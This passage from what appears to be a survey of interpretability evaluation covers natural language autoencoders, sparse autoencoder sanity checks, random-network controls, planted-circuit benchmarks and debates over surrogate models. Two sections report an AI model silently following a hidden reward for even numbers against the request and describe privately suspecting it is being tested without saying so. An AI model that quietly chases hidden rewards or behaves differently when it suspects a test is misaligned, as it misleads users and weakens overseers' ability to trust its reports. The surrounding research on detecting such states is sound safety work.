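Training was unstable when it started from plain copies of f, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, which the full training raised to 0.6–0.8. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to its starting style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while explained variance rose, so a good score does not require readable text.

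Readable text could also carry a private code between the two parts. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many details in the descriptions are still false. One description, produced from a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims were right more often when they described broad themes or recurred across neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

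### Editing the text to steer the model

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's real activation:

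$$h\;\to\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

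Inserting "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a snippet of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the resulting difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit did not name any odd number. However, the setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

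### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can reconstruct an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine a description that names some words the state responds to, such as "sorry", and adds the explanation that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The words identify the state and may be all the reconstructor needs, in which case deleting the explanation would leave the score unchanged. If the explanation does raise the score, it does so by moving $\hat h$ closer to $h$. A false statement, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would raise the score just as much if it moved $\hat h$ equally close.

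The training objective measures only how well the descriptions reconstruct activations at layer $l$, so it can't check a claim about what later layers do with those activations. If someone altered only the layers of $f$ that come after layer $l$, the activations at layer $l$ would stay the same and the same descriptions would get the same reconstruction errors, yet the activations might now have a different effect or none. The same limitation applies to a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error.

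Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the passage also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the passage, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be close to it. All the deleted claims were about the input text, as the original researchers acknowledge, so the experiment does not cover claims about the model's thinking.

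The steering results are the best reply to the argument. Changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's choice, so the edited words corresponded to something that affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but answer that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since each would respond to the steering in the same way.

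The two sides disagree less about the reconstruction score than the dispute suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and support their case studies with other evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Anthropic was less careful in its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where it wrote that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

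The main disagreement is over claims that nobody can check against a record, such as whether the model privately suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated the suspicion. In a set of real coding sessions, the descriptions mentioned testing 4% of the time. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away.

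Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. This is plausible for the realism edits but less convincing for the steering, because the researchers derived the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Still, a state that represents the topic of testing is not necessarily a belief that a test is under way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

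Šekrst and Geld propose a check that uses existing tools. A researcher edits the part of a description that says what the state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the researcher steers f with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether f behaves as the edited text implies. A failure would be hard to interpret. The rabbit edit failed about half the time, which may only mean that the autoencoder read the wrong layer or that the reconstruction was poor.

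## Checks on the explanation method itself

Explanation methods need testing because a faulty method can produce surrogates that look convincing individually. Researchers can run the method again with new random numbers to see whether its results are consistent, run it on an untrained network to see whether it reports structure the network never learned, and run it on a network whose mechanism they built themselves to see whether it recovers that mechanism.

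### Running the method again

Many methods depend on random numbers, so a second run can give a different answer. In Burger's experiment with LIME's linear surrogate, redrawing only the fitting data changed the most important feature for 8% of people. Sparse autoencoders vary far more. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights share only about 30% of their features. The other 70% could still be real, since a network may contain more real features than one autoencoder can hold, and each run may find a different selection. But the output of one run can't be treated as the definitive set of the network's features.

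The scores that researchers use to compare autoencoders vary too. Chanin ran SAEBench, the standard set of tests, five times on one published autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a score over the five runs, two autoencoders scored once each differ reliably, at 95% confidence, only if the gap exceeds

$$|\Delta|^{*}=t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

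On a test of how well five features identify a concept, the average score was 0.800, and the threshold for a meaningful difference between two autoencoders was 0.008. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether removing a few features damages the classifier for one concept but not for related ones. When the test removed 50 features, the average score was 0.094 and the threshold was 0.083, so one autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high as an average one for the difference to be meaningful.

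Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, give formal criteria for this kind of stability. They call the criterion for a single method "explanation method robustness". Let a case $z$ be an input together with its output, and let $E(z)$ be the method's explanation of it. Let $d_Z$ be a distance between cases and $d_E$ a distance between explanations. With thresholds $a$, $b$, $A$ and $B$, the criterion for any two cases $z$ and $w$ is

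$$d_Z(z,w)<a\;\Rightarrow\; d_E\big(E(z),E(w)\big)<b$$
$$d_Z(z,w)>A\;\Rightarrow\; d_E\big(E(z),E(w)\big)>B$$

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. Without the second condition, a method that returned the same explanation for everything would pass. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions to the second condition, because two different cases can share a correct explanation. They also state both conditions for whole models, with a distance $D(f,f')$ between two models in place of $d_Z$.

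Their other criterion, "explanatory robustness", compares methods. If two methods have the same goal, their explanations of the same case, $E_1(z)$ and $E_2(z)$, should be nearly the same after a translation $\phi$ that puts both in one format, such as turning Shapley values into a heat map:

$$d_E\big(E_1(z),\phi(E_2(z))\big)<c$$

Explanations of clearly different cases should differ. Schuster and Boge want each method to pass the test for single methods before anyone compares it with others. They let the context determine all the tolerances. They also cite studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

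The weak point is how to measure the distance between models. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' outputs, but allow measures that also consider architecture. On data from working thermometers, the greenhouse models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ have identical outputs, so an output-based distance would require the same explanation for both, even though they use different thermometers. A test of faithfulness needs to measure the distance between mechanisms, which requires already knowing the mechanisms that the explanation method was supposed to find.

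### Agreement between methods that share an assumption

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if their errors are independent. Schuster and Boge quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Suppose two methods each name the most important feature correctly 80% of the time, and there is only one wrong feature either could name. If their errors are independent, they agree in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of cases and are right in $0.64/0.68=94\%$ of those. If one shared assumption causes all the errors, they agree every time but are right only 80% of the time, no more often than either method alone.

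LIME and SHAP both assume that separate contributions add up to the output. Suppose one model multiplies two inputs and another averages them. Both return 1 at $x_1=x_2=1$, the point to be explained, and zero stands for an absent input. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models. LIME's linear fit gives the same coefficients if it weights all four combinations of present and absent inputs equally. The methods agree, but setting one input to zero reduces the first model's output to 0 and the second's only to 0.5.

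### Explanations of random networks

If a method finds a convincing explanation in a neural network with random weights, the same finding in a trained network is weak evidence of anything learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws this lesson from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for making many comparisons at once.

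In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for trained image classifiers with maps for networks of the same design but random weights, and many of the maps looked very similar. A map that looks convincing in both cases can't show what the network learned in training. Schuster and Boge count this result as a failure to give different models different explanations.

*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher runs the method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised ones, scores each explanation, and computes

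$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ the score for random network $b$. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is $1/21\approx0.048$, just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers showed a rising trend. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the probe itself can learn which words go with praise. For parts of speech, probes on BERT's middle layers did outperform those on the random networks.

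The result of a comparison with a random network depends on which parts are randomised. In an experiment on place names, the researchers kept a small model's trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Because both networks used the same word vectors, this difference shows what the trained layers add. If the word vectors had been randomised too, the difference would also have included the information they already contained.

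### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of them. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether the right words had been highlighted in new texts. In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random networks scored similarly. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random vector. A network can apparently score well just by representing each word consistently.

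The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on word piece $t$. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, while in random networks most features kept responding to one or a few word pieces. A feature that responds only to "Paris" is easy to label and gets a high score, so the score misses the difference.

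Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess had found a clear advantage for trained networks. Heap and colleagues also found a larger advantage in their smallest models. To explain the chess result, they suggest that words occur sparsely in a way that already matches their meanings, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

A defender of autoencoders can reply that a random network does compute something, because it passes on the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder may describe this correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this; they criticize the scores and do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, add that such scores do not separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the language models write and apply its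 label.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. Training a standard autoencoder sets both the encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and the decoder, which determines the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a milder version, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

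On Gemma-2-2B, the mild version scored nearly as well as full training. With one design, its explained variance was 0.79, against 0.85 for full training. With another, its average label score was 0.88, against 0.90. It also matched or beat full training at causal editing, where a researcher changes one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

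The mild version is less random than it sounds, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the decoder had plenty of room to learn. Freezing the decoder or encoder completely gave much worse results on two of the tests. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Scores stayed close only on the test of whether a single feature identifies a concept, at 0.70 for both the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder, and 0.65 for the frozen encoder. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

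### Random circuits of the same size

For circuits, a researcher can keep the trained network and choose the parts at random. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small. For each behaviour, Khadka used an attribution method to select 3,000 of the network's roughly 32,000 connections, and the program removed some of these. The program then found circuits for seven behaviours it had not been trained on. The circuit for choosing a pronoun had 628 connections and a circuit score of 0.997, where 1 means that the circuit's output matches the whole network's. A random set of 628 connections scored 0.00, as did the random sets for the other six behaviours.

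These results show that the scores don't come from size alone, but the control is easy to beat. A random selection breaks most of the paths from input to output, so even a circuit with many wrong parts could score higher. A harder control would keep the same number of connections in each layer, as Birardi and Paulo did when they matched random features to labelled ones. Khadka also checked the circuits against earlier research, and the program found 42 of the 44 components published for six of the behaviours. This is a stronger test, although the published lists may be incomplete.

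### Models with a planted mechanism

Researchers can use a random network to test whether an explanation method finds things that aren't there, but they need a network whose mechanism they already know to test whether the method detects a real mechanism.

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, builds such networks directly. The researcher writes a short program in a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr computes the weights. For example, if the program computes the share of letters so far that are "x", one part of the network marks each x with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks. The resulting weights look little like those of a trained network, because the compiler stores each variable separately.

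InterpBench, a 2024 collection from Rohan Gupta and colleagues, uses training to produce more natural weights. The researchers assign each step of a known algorithm to a part of the network, then train the network to match the algorithm both on ordinary examples and under interchange interventions. Interventions on parts outside the circuit must leave the output unchanged.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines one planted model with four ordinary language models. The planted model completes sentences about Mary and John, and every connection in its circuit is known. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

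Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so there the benchmark measures behaviour. If $m$ is the lead of the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt, a circuit $C$ recovers the share

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(f)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. If the leads are 4 for the whole network, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, the share is $6/8=0.75$. Mueller and colleagues compute it for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and summarise the curve in two ways:

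$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-F(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $k$ is the share of connections kept. A high CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the whole network. CMD measures distance from the network's own behaviour, with 0 the best score, so it is the relevant one for a surrogate.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest results on this benchmark, from an open competition. No circuit method was best in every case. Discarding connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples gave very low CMD on most of the tasks where it was tried, including 0.01 and 0.02 on sentences like the one about Mary, but 0.45 on one multiple-choice task. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR, up to 2.43 on GPT-2. A CPR that far above 1 means the circuits favoured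 the right answer much more strongly than the network did.

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as the country a city belongs to. On Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search was right on 58% of interchange interventions for this variable, averaged over layers, compared with 53% for selected neurons and 50% for selected autoencoder features. Two non-linear extensions of the search reached 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible maps may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on random networks, which shows that this can happen. The 70% result therefore needs a random-network control before it is treated as progress.

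Testing a score on data whose true features are known can also show that the score is unreliable. Chanin made artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them, each with room for 4,096 features. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder by copying in the 4,096 most common true features. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal, an SAEBench measure of how well removing features removes a classifier's bias. Scores on Targeted Probe Perturbation, at its usual setting, had almost no correlation with how closely an autoencoder's features matched the true ones. Tests of whether a few features identify a concept reflected this match much better, though nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on the easiest concepts.

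### Suppressor variables in synthetic data

Researchers can also build a dataset in which they know which features determine the label, train an ordinary model on it, and check whether the explanation identifies those features. This takes less work, but a correct explanation can be marked wrong if the model learned to rely on other features.

Suppose a label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features are

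$$x_1=y+n_1,\qquad x_2=n_2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second feature carries no information about the label by itself. But it helps to estimate the noise in the first, so the best linear model is $f(x)=x_1-0.8x_2$. Its noise has a variance of $1-0.8^2=0.36$, and it predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, compared with 84% for $x_1$ alone. So $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, like the hum in the earlier microphone example.

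For the input $(1, 1.5)$, the Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and −1.2 for $x_2$. Someone looking for causes or signs of the label would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ matters most. Stefan Haufe and colleagues have used data of this kind to test attribution methods, counting credit to a suppressor such as $x_2$ as an error. But raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the model's output by 0.8, and a surrogate that gave $x_2$ no weight would predict no change.

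A benchmark with planted data therefore has to specify whether the correct answer concerns the label or the model. Even then, a trained model may not have learned the intended rule. A network that ignored $x_2$ would still be right 84% of the time, and a method that correctly reported that $x_2$ was unused would fail a test that required both features.

### Whether success on planted mechanisms carries over

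The main objection to planted mechanisms is that a method may find a compiled circuit because its parts are cleanly separated, then fail on a trained network where many computations overlap. Arad and colleagues report benchmark results that allow a rough comparison. All the methods in the table use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. The integrated-gradient (IG) versions average the gradients over several steps between two prompts.

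| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, values from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Every method beats random ranking on both kinds of model, and the best method on the planted circuit is also best or tied for best on the ordinary models. But EAP with average values comes second on the planted circuit and last of the four on GPT-2 and Qwen. This reversal could be due to the different measures used. The planted column compares connections with the true circuit, while CMD compares behaviour after connections are ablated using values from altered prompts, which favours methods that use the same values. Geng and colleagues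 found that these standards can conflict even within one planted model, where 30 other circuits agreed with the network more often than the true circuit did. Computing CMD for the planted model as well would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the model.

Results may not carry over from one artificial model to another. Chanin varied the design of the artificial activations within reasonable limits. Across these designs, the correlation between Spurious Correlation Removal and feature quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a researcher who tried only the most favourable design would have recommended the score.

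The two scores that did badly on Chanin's artificial data also failed on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that failure on planted features is more informative than success, because a method that can't solve an easy case should do no better on a hard one. Their artificial data contained 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, despite an explained variance of 0.71. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common.

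This case may not be easy, however. The features were independent, which is simpler than in a real network, but there were 32 of them for every dimension, and nobody knows the corresponding ratio for a language model. On other artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that a standard autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly when it was large enough and had the right sparsity penalty.

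## How much a useful surrogate may simplify or distort

Even a surrogate that passes controls for randomness and recovers planted mechanisms will leave things out, and will usually misrepresent some part of f. Whether it is still useful depends on which parts are false and what the user does with them. Critics and defenders of surrogates disagree mostly about how to tell a helpful simplification from a misleading one.

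### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should give up surrogates and use inherently interpretable models. These are models whose form is restricted so that people can follow the calculation, such as short rule lists. The argument runs as follows:

1. A surrogate that matched f completely would be f, and nobody would need the original. Every surrogate is therefore wrong somewhere.
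2. Users can't know for certain whether a particular explanation is correct, so they can't trust the surrogate, and so they can't trust f either.
3. For most high-stakes problems, someone can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.
4. Organisations should therefore use the interpretable model.

A readable surrogate that matched a model on every input could replace the model. If ten rules reproduced all of a bank's loan decisions, for example, the bank could use those rules instead. But a local surrogate can be exact without being a copy of the whole model. A network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs is exactly linear within each of many regions, so a linear surrogate can match it perfectly inside one region.

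Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with the original model only 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so a user can't rely on any of them. But anyone who can run the original model can check whether the surrogate gives the same output on a particular case, and discard the explanation if it doesn't. This check can't detect a surrogate that matches the model's output for different reasons.

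Rudin gives an example from criminal justice of how a surrogate can match a model's predictions for the wrong reason. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data that Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could match such a model closely with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with other factors. The linear model could not show whether COMPAS uses race, because race and the factors correlated with it can produce similar predictions. Rudin would call such models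 "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and the term fits any surrogate that has passed only a test of output fidelity.

### Whether interpretable models can replace black boxes

The evidence for replacement is strongest for tables of meaningful features. Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

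- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The two had similar rates of both kinds of error. The short list is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake ($1-0.99^{130}$).

COMPAS is an awkward example, though, because its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. A project on power failures in New York City provides better evidence. Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes a study by Jung and colleagues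 of 165,000 bail cases, in which a checklist with two features, age and previous failure to appear in court, did as well as random forests that used 64.

Rudin suggests a legal rule that would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would usefully provide evidence, case by case, of whether interpretable models can match black boxes.

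For language, the best test so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained to route its predictions through concepts. Just before the output layer, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of concept directions and a remainder. The score $\ell_y$ of a candidate word $y$ therefore splits exactly:

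$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. Deleting a concept's term at this point changes the score by exactly $\phi_c(y)$. For this one intervention, the explanation is causally useful by construction.

The concept layer seems to reduce ability moderately. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the benchmark average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in their training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that the layer caused a small, fixed shift in how performance scales rather than a penalty that grows with computation.

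Madsen and colleagues report that concepts supply 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score, but how much of this a person can read is less clear. The figure counts both the model's 33,732 labelled concepts and about three times as many that it learned without labels. If the labelled concepts contributed 1 to a word's score, the unlabelled ones 3 and the remainder 0.5, the reported share would be $4/4.5=89\%$, although labelled concepts would supply only 22%. A labelled concept may also carry information that its label doesn't cover, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

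The labels gave only partial control at the end of the main training run. On scales from 0 to 2, steering by strengthening a concept's direction put more of the concept into the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength tried. The researchers attributed both problems to the lack of steering during training and added a steering phase to the next stage.

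Most importantly, the readable sum is only the model's last step. An ordinary transformer decides which concepts are active, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make all of it understandable. Rudin's claim that interpretable models supply their own faithful explanations therefore holds only for that last step. Someone who wants to know why a concept became active still needs a surrogate or a circuit. An auditor also needs one to assess a model that a company already uses and won't replace.

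### Fleisher's defence of false models

Rudin's argument also assumes that a false picture of f can't teach people much about f. Fleisher (2022) disagrees in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. As Fleisher reconstructs the complaint, critics argue that surrogates probably give no significant understanding because they compute a different function from f and sometimes give different outputs. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both defects but points out that many successful scientific models have them too.

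Fleisher gives the example of vampire bats, which feed neighbours that failed to find blood that night. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a model that falsely assumes bats meet only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and genetic mixing, which makes it easier to see that bats that return favours do better in the long run.

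Philosophers call a model's deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher says they make the model simple enough to understand, flag factors that make no difference by setting them to zero, and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME does all three, since it yields a short equation, greys out the parts of a picture that did not matter, and concentrates on inputs close to the one being explained.

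The comparison between surrogates and scientific idealizations is weakest on flagging, the use of a zero to signal that a factor is negligible. A physicist who sets a force to zero has a reason to think the force is negligible. LIME gives nonzero weight to at most $K$ features, however many the model $f$ uses. If the user sets $K$ to 6 and ten words affect the output, at least four of those words get zero weight because of that setting. A reader who interprets the zeros as Fleisher suggests will wrongly conclude that those words don't affect the output.

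Fleisher concludes only that being false in places doesn't, in principle, disqualify a surrogate from giving understanding. This answers the claim that surrogates can never give understanding, but leaves open whether any particular surrogate does. Fleisher accepts that successful uses of LIME may be rare at present, since explanation methods give conflicting results and attackers can fool them.

### What makes the ideal gas law's falsehoods harmless

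The ideal gas law is the standard example of a useful falsehood:

$$PV=nRT$$

It relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas through a constant $R$, and it treats the molecules as if they had no size and exerted no forces on each other. Real molecules do both, and physicists know how much difference this makes. A more accurate equation adds a series of corrections:

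$$\frac{PV}{nRT}=1+\frac{B(T)}{v}+\frac{C(T)}{v^2}+\dots$$

where $v=V/n$ is the volume per mole, and $B$ and $C$ depend on the forces between molecules. For carbon dioxide near room temperature, $B$ is about −0.12 litres per mole. At atmospheric pressure $v$ is about 24.5 litres, so the first correction is 0.5%. If someone compresses the gas to a fiftieth of that volume, the same correction is about 24%.

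Users of the ideal gas law know where it works, roughly how wrong it is elsewhere, and that the forces it omits don't matter at low pressure because the molecules are far apart. They can also check the pressure with a gauge before deciding whether to use the law.

*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) contrasts the gas law with a nitrogen pollution model from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shifted blame from roads to farms, distorting what people wanted to learn from the model, and modellers later removed the 5-kilometre limit. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what made the nitrogen model misleading.

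A linear surrogate can have something like the gas law's guarantee if f is smooth. Let g be the tangent to f at $x$, the linear function with the same value and slopes there. If $L$ is an upper limit on how sharply f curves nearby, then for any change $\delta$ to the input

$$|f(x+\delta)-g(x+\delta)|\le \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

With $L=4$ and a tolerance of 0.02, the surrogate's error is acceptable for changes of size up to 0.1. For the same reason, omitted interactions matter little when changes are small. Take $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the tangent is $g=x_1+x_2-1$. The error is $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$. It is 0.01 if both inputs rise by 0.1 ($f$ returns 1.21 and $g$ returns 1.20), but 1 if both fall to zero ($f$ returns 0 and $g$ returns −1).

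LIME as normally used lacks this guarantee. It alters inputs by deleting whole words or patches, which are large changes, and its default width depends on the number of features, not on how sharply f curves. For a large network, a useful value of $L$ is usually unknown. A random forest has no finite $L$, because its output jumps at every threshold.

Someone with access to $f$ can measure the surrogate's range of validity even if they can't derive it. They can draw inputs at increasing distances from $x$, run $f$ and the surrogate on each, and report the distance at which the error exceeds the tolerance. This test doesn't explain why the omitted factors don't matter within that range. Without an explanation, the range applies only to inputs like those sampled.

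### Sullivan's conditions applied to LIME

Sullivan's SIDEs framework ("Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'") divides the evaluation of an idealisation into four phases. An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard of each phase and the phases fit together. Sullivan evaluates LIME as a minimalist idealisation, one that keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only the rest.

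| Phase | Condition for success | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The purpose suits the setting | Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to establish trust, which may or may not require understanding |
| Idealisation practice | The practice has a justification and serves the purpose | Minimalist idealisation fits the stated aims, but the field has not settled on a practice |
| Ideals and rules | A rule captures the aim, and the method passes a test of it | Agreement with f is imperfect, and attackers can hide the most important feature |
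| User-facing explanation | The presentation fits the purpose, and users recognise its limits | Earlier research found that users considered LIME unintuitive |

The rules phase has the most exact content. Under the rule that Sullivan calls "map", $g(x)=f(x)$ for every input. LIME fails it. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with f about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. The "elimination" rule concerns the set $I$ of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. If $X$ is the full set of features in an input, removing any of the supposedly irrelevant ones must leave the decision unchanged:

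$$f(X\setminus Y)=f(X)\quad\text{for every } Y\subseteq I$$

A weaker version of either rule requires only that the rule hold with a probability above some threshold. Sullivan doubts that even a threshold of 0.8 would be enough for a claim about causes, but accepts that a probabilistic rule may suit someone looking for bugs.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination. Retention tests, which keep the highest-ranked features and replace the rest, come close, but they test only one subset of features, and the rule covers every subset.

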